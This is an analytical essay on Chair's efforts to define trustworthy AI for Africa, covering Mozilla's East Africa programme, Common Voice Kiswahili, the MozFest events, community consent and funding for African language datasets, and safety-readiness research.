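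Mokoele's interviews cannot show how many rejections were wrong. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign whose leader appears in the film, have since challenged in court how the government runs the grant. The government appealed the first ruling, and in August 2026 the case was still awaiting a hearing at the Supreme Court of Appeal, according to Polity's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

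**Worldcoin in Kenya.** Oyier, a privacy lawyer, set out to study how Worldcoin had persuaded Kenyans to let it scan their irises in exchange for cryptocurrency. Oyier planned to look at deceptive design, gaps in policy and better ways to protect people who needed the money, but does not appear to have published any results.

Kenyan civil society groups, including the Katiba Institute, challenged Worldcoin's collection of biometric data in court, and Kenya Law (2025) published the High Court's judgment that May. The judge found the collection unconstitutional because Worldcoin had not carried out a data protection impact assessment, and ordered it to delete the data, as allAfrica's *Kenya* reported. *Kenya deletes Sam Altman's Worldcoin biometric data* (Kanali, 2026) reports that the data protection regulator confirmed the deletion in January 2026. Nothing suggests that Oyier's project influenced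 the case. But the judgment does support one of Chair's recommendations, because the missing impact assessment gave the claimants something definite to prove.

### Common Voice in East Africa

Mozilla's work on African speech data began before the Mradi. Volunteers in Rwanda had recorded more than 1,700 hours of Kinyarwanda in two years, and developers were testing a Covid-19 information chatbot trained on the recordings, according to Mozilla's *Announcing 3 New Common Voice Fellows* (2021). That project led donors to fund the Kiswahili work that Chair joined in 2021.

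A volunteer records themselves reading a sentence from a screen, and other volunteers listen to the clip and vote on whether it matches the text. Developers can then train software on the approved clips and their text.

The voting catches misread sentences but does not balance the mix of speakers. Contributors need a device, an internet connection, spare time and the ability to read Kiswahili. The method therefore tends to leave out people who cannot read easily, even though serving them is one of the main reasons to build speech technology.

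Mozilla knew that volunteers would not be representative unless someone recruited for variety. According to its *Common Voice*, Mozilla asked one of its community fellows, Rebecca Ryakitimbo Mwimbi, to build groups of contributors who differed in gender, age, region, accent and everyday usage. Siminyu, Mwimbi and others also worked with linguists on Kiswahili test recordings designed to prevent demographic bias, and published a paper on them in 2022. These were sensible steps, but they don't show how many women ended up in the dataset.

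In March 2022, Mozilla offered $400,000 for products built on the Kiswahili voice data, particularly in farming and finance, and for people cut off from digital services by gender, income or location, according to its *Common Voice Announces $400,000 in Awards for Kiswahili Voice Technologies* (2022). The donors were the same as in 2021, so this money may have been part of the $3.4 million. Unlike the IRL Fund, the awards were open to companies.

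Five of the eight winning projects that Abuya described were for farmers or herders. One, from the University of Westminster, was an audio chatbot for women farmers in Kenya that would work without the internet. Badili Innovations, a Kenyan firm, was building a system to tell herders about livestock disease in spoken Kiswahili. The other three covered savings groups, business registration and, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, women's rights to own and inherit land.

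Mozilla has publicised Kiazi Bora, a voice app for women in rural Tanzania, more than most of the others. The app gives advice on growing and selling orange-fleshed sweet potatoes, a nutritious crop that farmers often overlook. The Mozilla Foundation credits it with improving women's nutrition, earning potential and social standing. These are large claims for a funder to make about its own grantee, and confirming them would take a survey comparing the app's users with similar women who did not have it.

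In March 2023, Mozilla and GIZ, the German development agency, published a report on lessons from their work on Kinyarwanda, Kiswahili and Luganda (Mozilla, *New Report*, 2023). Krewer, an independent consultant, wrote the report, *Creating community-driven datasets* (2023), and Chair was one of five people who reviewed its content. Krewer interviewed fellows, coordinators, volunteers and donors who knew the work well. But GIZ had helped to fund the project and was responsible for the publication, so the report is an insiders' guide to building a dataset rather than an outside assessment.

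Common Voice grew from about 9,000 hours of speech in 60 languages in 2021 to more than 30,000 hours in over 180 languages by June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* (2025). These figures are worldwide, and the language count treats a language with a few hours of speech the same as one with thousands.

Even with more data, it remains unclear whether speech recognition works equally well for everyone. In *AfriBED*, Sikasote, Suleman and Buys (2026) tested this in Bemba and Nyanja, two languages widely spoken in Zambia. They had men and women, including both native and non-native speakers, read the same sentences, so that differences in the text could not explain differences in the results. They then adapted existing speech models to each language and measured the share of characters the models got wrong.

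All the models did worse with non-native speakers. In Bemba they did slightly worse with women, but in Nyanja they did worse with men. With one model, the error rate in Nyanja was 37 percent for men and 29 percent for women. Almost all of that gap came from non-native speakers, because the error rate was about 25 percent for both male and female native speakers but 55 percent for male non-native speakers. Background noise in the Nyanja recordings may account for some of the errors.

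The study did not test Common Voice's Kiswahili data, and its speakers were all university students, so it cannot show how well the software understands an older woman in a village. It does suggest that recruiting more women is not enough, and that developers also have to test each language separately and look at combinations such as gender and native language, which is consistent with Chair's use of intersectionality.

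A newer dispute concerns who benefits from the recordings. Common Voice releases them into the public domain, so anyone can use them without payment or permission. At the June 2025 discussion, which Mark Irura of the Mozilla Foundation moderated, the Kenyan intellectual property scholar Melissa Omino argued that consent is not the same as ownership, and that open sharing can leave communities with the risks while others take the value. She and the computational linguist Lilian Wanzare favoured licences that return some benefit to the language's speakers. Open release lets a small Kenyan start-up use thousands of recordings it could never afford to collect, but large foreign companies can use them too and are far better able to profit from them.

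### What happened to the Mradi

Mozilla was still expanding the programme in 2023. It said it had funded twice as many projects in the region as the year before, and it sponsored seven regional events. The Mradi's own grants were small by the foundation's standards. The IRL Fund and the research grants totalled about $410,000, while Mozilla put its worldwide spending on trustworthy AI grants at $75 million over five years. Other Mozilla schemes also funded African projects, so Africa received more from Mozilla than the Mradi's grants alone.

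Ncube's study came out under the Mradi's name in November 2024, a month after the foundation closed its global programmes division. Mozilla does not appear to have announced a new round of IRL or research grants since, or to have formally announced the programme's end. Most likely the Mradi stopped funding new work around the time of the cuts, and the grants already under way continued until they finished. Common Voice survived the cuts, and Irura was representing the foundation on African language data in June 2025.

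Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of the Mradi. In 2023 Mozilla began a retrospective of its Creative Media Awards, a separate scheme for artists, but there is no sign of an equivalent for the Africa programme. Evidence of the programme's results therefore comes mostly from Mozilla, its donors and the people it paid. Their accounts are reliable enough on who received money and what they made with it, but give little basis for judging whether farmers, voters or patients benefited.

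## Who does Chair think should define trustworthy AI for Africa?

Chair thinks Africans should decide what makes AI trustworthy in Africa, starting with the communities whose languages and labour are used to build it. Her fullest statement of this view is about language data and dates from 2026, after she left Mozilla. But she was already trying to put it into practice in 2023 with MozFest House, a regional edition of the Mozilla Festival.

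### The festivals in Nairobi and Lusaka

MozFest House Kenya took place in Nairobi on 21 and 22 September 2023, under the theme "Mobilizing African Communities for Trustworthy AI". When the Mozilla Foundation (2023) announced the event that July, Chair called it "an unapologetic regional convening to speak truth to power". That power belonged mostly to large technology companies, whose conduct in Africa Mozilla likened to colonial extraction.

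Chair opened the festival with J. Bob Alotta and later closed it. According to the Mozilla Foundation's account, to which Chair contributed, both said they wanted people from different fields to lead in working out what would make AI trustworthy in the region. The foundation counted more than 200 participants, while The Star reported more than 300.

Shortly before the event, the Mozilla Foundation (2023) published a programme of more than 30 sessions. In one, Rutendo Chabikwa and Nancy Salem gave a feminist reading of African regional AI policies, much as Chair had done with data protection law. Another was about whether digital identity schemes in East Africa would carry old discrimination into new systems. Five Mozilla-supported projects also presented their work, and Masakhane Web, a translation platform for African languages, won.

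The keynote speaker was Daniel Motaung, who had screened graphic material for Facebook through the outsourcing company Sama for $2.20 an hour. He had applied for the job thinking he would work with newspapers. He developed post-traumatic stress disorder and sued Facebook's owner, Meta. In Nairobi he called for a global union of content moderators, better pay, and a place for moderators in high-level discussions at technology companies. Chair told The Star that Sama's workers had had no labour protections, and she thought it notable that Kenyan courts had made foreign companies answer for what they did in Kenya.

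The next African edition was in Lusaka on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its theme was "Collective Action for Trustworthy AI", according to ITWeb's *AI-focused MozFestival heads to Zambia* (2024). *Mozilla Festival House Zambia* (2024) names the payments company Visa as the presenting sponsor and quotes Koliwe Majama for the Africa team. It does not mention Chair, who may already have left.

Oluwatosin Iseniyi of BudgIT, a civic technology group focused on Nigeria's public finances, described one Lusaka session (Iseniyi, in *Reflecting on Trustworthy AI in Africa*). The facilitator, Adeboro Odunlami, urged African countries to create and regulate technology instead of only consuming it. Iseniyi showed a website that lets Nigerians follow government spending, and participants from Namibia, Kenya, Zimbabwe and Botswana wanted to know whether something similar could work in their countries. Although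 he was promoting his employer's product, exchanges like this help justify holding the festival.

Neither festival could make rules for anyone. The Amsterdam festival, earlier in 2023, did produce a covenant on protecting young people online, but Mozilla reported nothing comparable from Nairobi. It is also somewhat awkward that Mozilla led the Nairobi festival, since by the Mozilla Foundation's own account the first African MozFest, in Uganda in 2014, was "entirely community-led". Africans such as Chair were among the staff who ran the Nairobi programme, but they worked for an American foundation.

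### Chair's argument

Chair set out her position in an interview that AI Now Institute (2026) published before that February's AI summit in India. The podcast Computer Says Maybe broadcast parts of the same conversation, including some remarks missing from the edited transcript. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Communities did the early work on their own languages. Before the pandemic, Chair recalls, people "laughed out of rooms" anyone who talked about AI in Africa, because the continent still had a problem with internet access.
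2. Technology companies took an interest only when they saw a market. "Follow the money", she advises.
3. The people who did the early work often cannot get into the rooms where others make the rules. A visa comes too late, or the flight costs too much.
4. Outsiders working without speakers get languages wrong. An AI tool once gave Chair a name that sounded familiar in her own language. When she asked where it came from, the tool could only tell her that it sounded African.
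5. So the communities should lead the making of datasets and have a real say in the rules.

Chair knows the third premise from experience. In her TechCabal profile, she remembers late-night conversations about visa troubles with colleagues from Brazil, India and Kenya. She now turns down some panels so that others can speak, and recommends younger researchers to organisers. This doesn't help people who can't get a visa.

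The second premise is too sweeping. Google and its African partners began collecting speech for a dataset called WAXAL in January 2021, around the time Chair says the companies did not care. Google did not launch the dataset until February 2026, so it would have looked late to an outsider. Masakhane, the research community behind Chair's present employer, still started before WAXAL, in 2019.

Coming first earns people credit and perhaps a hearing, but it doesn't give them a right to govern either. The fourth premise supports the conclusion better, especially when combined with Chair's point elsewhere in the interview that a language is part of a person's identity and its speakers are exposed if someone misuses the data. People who know the most and have the most to lose have a strong claim to be in charge.

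Chair wants linguists, sociologists, governments and teachers to work with communities, along with African companies that would build products from the data at home. On the podcast she said it was "not sustainable" to keep everything at community level. The Masakhane African Languages Hub has made a similar case to the United Nations. In Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty*, the Hub calls for the UN's dialogue on AI governance to give weight to community, indigenous knowledge and Ubuntu, a southern African ethic in which people depend on one another for their humanity.

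### The risks of recording a language

Chair doubts that digitising a language always helps the people who speak it. Her first worry is surveillance. A government that wants to monitor calls in a language without speech recognition has to hire people who understand it. Once the software exists, it can transcribe and search thousands of hours of conversation. Some African countries also have weak data protection or access-to-information laws, so people may hand over recordings without knowing what they will be used for.

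She also expects trouble between language groups, because a project that starts with one group's language can look like favouritism where relations are already tense. She asks who gains, since most of the value leaves the community if speakers supply the recordings and foreign firms build and sell the products.

Leaving a language out also has dangers. Global Voices' *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (2026) describes harmful posts, including hate speech in Swahili, that stay online because automated moderation cannot read them. A false claim that Ethiopian troops had seized Eritrea's Red Sea port spread widely on Facebook before fact-checkers debunked it. Software that would help moderators find hate speech would also help police find critics. The safeguards Chair wants before collection would delay it, but they also help decide which use is likelier.

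### When a community refuses

Chair has come across communities that do not want their language digitised. Younger people may want to record it to connect with their families, while their elders say "absolutely not". On one project, somebody objected that a recorded voice could be used for witchcraft, which Chair considers a valid point within that person's culture. She thinks a project should document a refusal clearly and accept it. But she admits that others will keep pressing for digitisation and that nobody has clear authority to settle the matter, and says "I don't have the answer".

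Individual consent does not protect the people who refuse. Google's partners recorded only four to eight speakers per language for the part of WAXAL used to train synthetic voices. If eight willing people are enough to build a synthetic voice for a language, other speakers' objections have little practical effect.

There is a decent argument that a divided community should wait, because it can still agree to release a dataset next year but can't recall an open one after strangers have downloaded it. The argument fails for a language with a handful of elderly speakers, because in ten years there may be no one left to record. In that case, the young people could perhaps preserve the language by making recordings that stay within the community.

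A similar approach has worked in New Zealand. On the same podcast, the journalist Karen Hao described how a Māori radio station built speech recognition for its archive. The station first asked the community whether people wanted the tool, then explained what data it needed and how it would protect that data. Within days of launching a recording competition, it had enough data to train a first model. But the station had been broadcasting in Māori for decades and people trusted it. Many African languages probably have no institution that is as established and trusted.

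### Who speaks for the community?

Chair suggests going to the chief or village headman, who signs off on such projects, and bringing in state-recognised language councils. Both are sensible places to start, but consulting them isn't enough. She points out that patriarchal norms, like those she found in Khayelitsha, can keep women from taking part in data collection, and a headman may be one of the people upholding those norms. A language council may depend on the same state whose surveillance she fears.

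A project that consults only recognised leaders is likely to hear mostly from older men. It would help to ask women and young people separately, and to let each person opt out of anything the chief has agreed to. Chair has no voting rule for cases where the groups disagree about the language as a whole. There may be no general rule, and each community may have to work out its own.

### Two thousand languages

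In *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI*, Chair (2026) says the Hub aims to record 500 hours of speech in each of 50 languages. She expects that much data to bring a model's word error rate close to 10 percent. This rate is the number of mistakes in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken.

Africa has more than 2,000 languages, but Gwadabe and Taban, two Masakhane staff, estimate in their presentation *From Data to Impact* that roughly 50 major ones have nearly one billion speakers on a continent of 1.5 billion people. The remaining languages are harder to cover, and academic interest does not reach them on its own. CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI* (2026) cites a review of more than 800 publications in which the 20 most-studied languages took up a major share.

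Communities can lead the work of recording their languages, but they need outside funding. *Not lost in translation* (African Business, 2026) reports that African Next Voices, which had a $2.2 million Gates Foundation grant, produced 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages. That is roughly $240 an hour if the grant covered the whole cost. At that price, and with the same average of 500 hours per language, the Hub's 50 languages would cost around $6 million and 2,000 languages around $240 million. The second figure is probably too low, because small languages in remote places, some without a standard spelling, should cost more per hour.

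### The case for company money

The WAXAL dataset is the best argument for letting a large company pay for data collection. It contains over 14,100 hours of speech in 27 languages, according to *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026). Five African organisations, including Makerere University and the University of Ghana, led the collection. The collectors showed people pictures and asked them to describe what they saw, which produces more natural speech than reading aloud. Participants gave informed consent, and the local experts who transcribed the recordings earned well above the average local hourly wage.

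The researchers then trained three existing speech models on the data and tested them on speakers who were not in the training data. With OpenAI's Whisper, the average word error rate across 19 languages fell from 122 percent to 51 percent. (The rate can exceed 100 percent because a model may insert words that nobody said.) Meta's MMS, the most accurate of the three, ended at 42 percent. These are big improvements, but 42 percent is still far above the 10 percent Chair hopes for, and a transcript with two errors for every five words is no use in a clinic. Partners had transcribed only 10 to 17 percent of the audio, so the models have room to improve.

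Abdoulaye Diack, who manages the project at Google, responded to the worry about dependence in TechCabal's *How Google wants to teach AI Africa's 2,000 languages*. He said Google had mostly provided "guidance and funding" and that the data belonged to the partners. Developers can build commercial products with the data without using Google's software. He said he did not want his own data misused, but what mattered most was "that we are not left behind".

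Much of this is what Chair asks for, and she cites a project by Google and the University of Ghana, on people whose speech differs from the standard, as a good example. The weak point is control, because the owners are universities, companies and other organisations rather than the 5,021 people whose transcribed speech is in the collection. The licence also lets anyone use the data, commercially or otherwise, as long as they give credit, so even the owners have little say after release. *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data* describes an alternative from a project called Lanafrica, where researchers use the data for free but commercial users sign agreements that send support back to the language communities. This gives speakers more, but it adds paperwork for the small African start-ups that open data is supposed to help.

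### Following the money to Mozilla and the Hub

Chair's advice to follow the money also applies to her own employers. Outside donors, including the Gates Foundation, helped fund her first job at Mozilla. Visa sponsored the Lusaka festival and has a commercial interest in how Africans pay for things, though nothing suggests that the company influenced the programme.

The Hub has closer ties to the companies. Chair lists its funding partners as the Gates Foundation, Canada's International Development Research Centre with the British foreign office, Google's charitable arm Google.org, and Microsoft's AI for Good Lab. Google and Microsoft want to sell AI in the markets that African-language data would open. Devex's *Donors commit 10M to include African languages in AI models* reports that the Gates Foundation had also talked to Microsoft, OpenAI and Google about adding languages to their models.

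LINGUA Africa, a funding call that the Masakhane African Languages Hub launched in 2026 with Microsoft, Google.org and the Gates Foundation, shows how the arrangement works. HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026) lists grants of $50,000 to $250,000, plus credits worth up to $400,000 for Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. A winner that builds its system on free credits may well become a paying customer when the credits run out. The Hub received over 800 applications and describes itself as the leader of the initiative. But in *LINGUA Africa Open Call*, Microsoft thanks the Hub and the other two partners for their "support throughout the evaluation and selection process", which sounds more like a joint decision. Five of the 26 winners are based outside Africa: three in the United States, one in France and one in the United Arab Emirates.

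None of this refutes Chair's argument about who should control language data, which can be right even if Google helps to pay her salary. The list of winners includes very small languages, such as Tjwao and Doma, that a company interested only in its market would have skipped. But by her own test, the Hub needs to show that it can turn its funders down. Published rules on who chooses the languages would be a start, and a case in which the Hub dropped a language because its speakers objected would be stronger evidence. Chair says the Hub is working on guidance for licensing, attribution and safeguarding.

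### What exclusion costs

Turning the money down would also have drawbacks. Chair gives the example of a health care system that offers reliable advice in English and misleading advice in Hausa, which holds its users to "unequal standards". Developers may not notice the problem, because they do most of their safety testing in English. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) is a benchmark for the filters meant to stop AI systems from producing harmful answers. It tested 15 models with queries that 155 experts in fields such as health had designed to cause trouble in African settings, and found that English-centred tests overestimate how safe the models are in other languages.

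Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, assessed which languages have enough data and model support for safety testing. The researchers, several of them from Masakhane, rated 15 languages fully ready, including Swahili, Hausa, Zulu and Amharic. They rated another 10 mostly ready and 33 emerging, and said all the others need "foundational support". African languages made up less than 0.5 percent of the documents in one large collection of web text used to train models. In the researchers' tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered well in Swahili but often failed or switched to English when prompted in Fon, Tigrinya or Oromo.

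GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models probably do better. The report also measures readiness for testing rather than harm, so it cannot show how many people have received dangerous advice. Its criterion on national AI policies is unreliable, because it counts South Africa among 12 countries that have one, although the government withdrew its draft in April 2026.

The ranking could also worsen the rivalry Chair worries about. Azime and colleagues want it to guide investment, but languages score higher if they already have more data and speakers, so investment based on the ranking would tend to go to the languages that need it least. The bottom category was set before scoring began. It contains every African language missing from FLORES-200, a set of test translations that Meta created, except Nigerian Pidgin.
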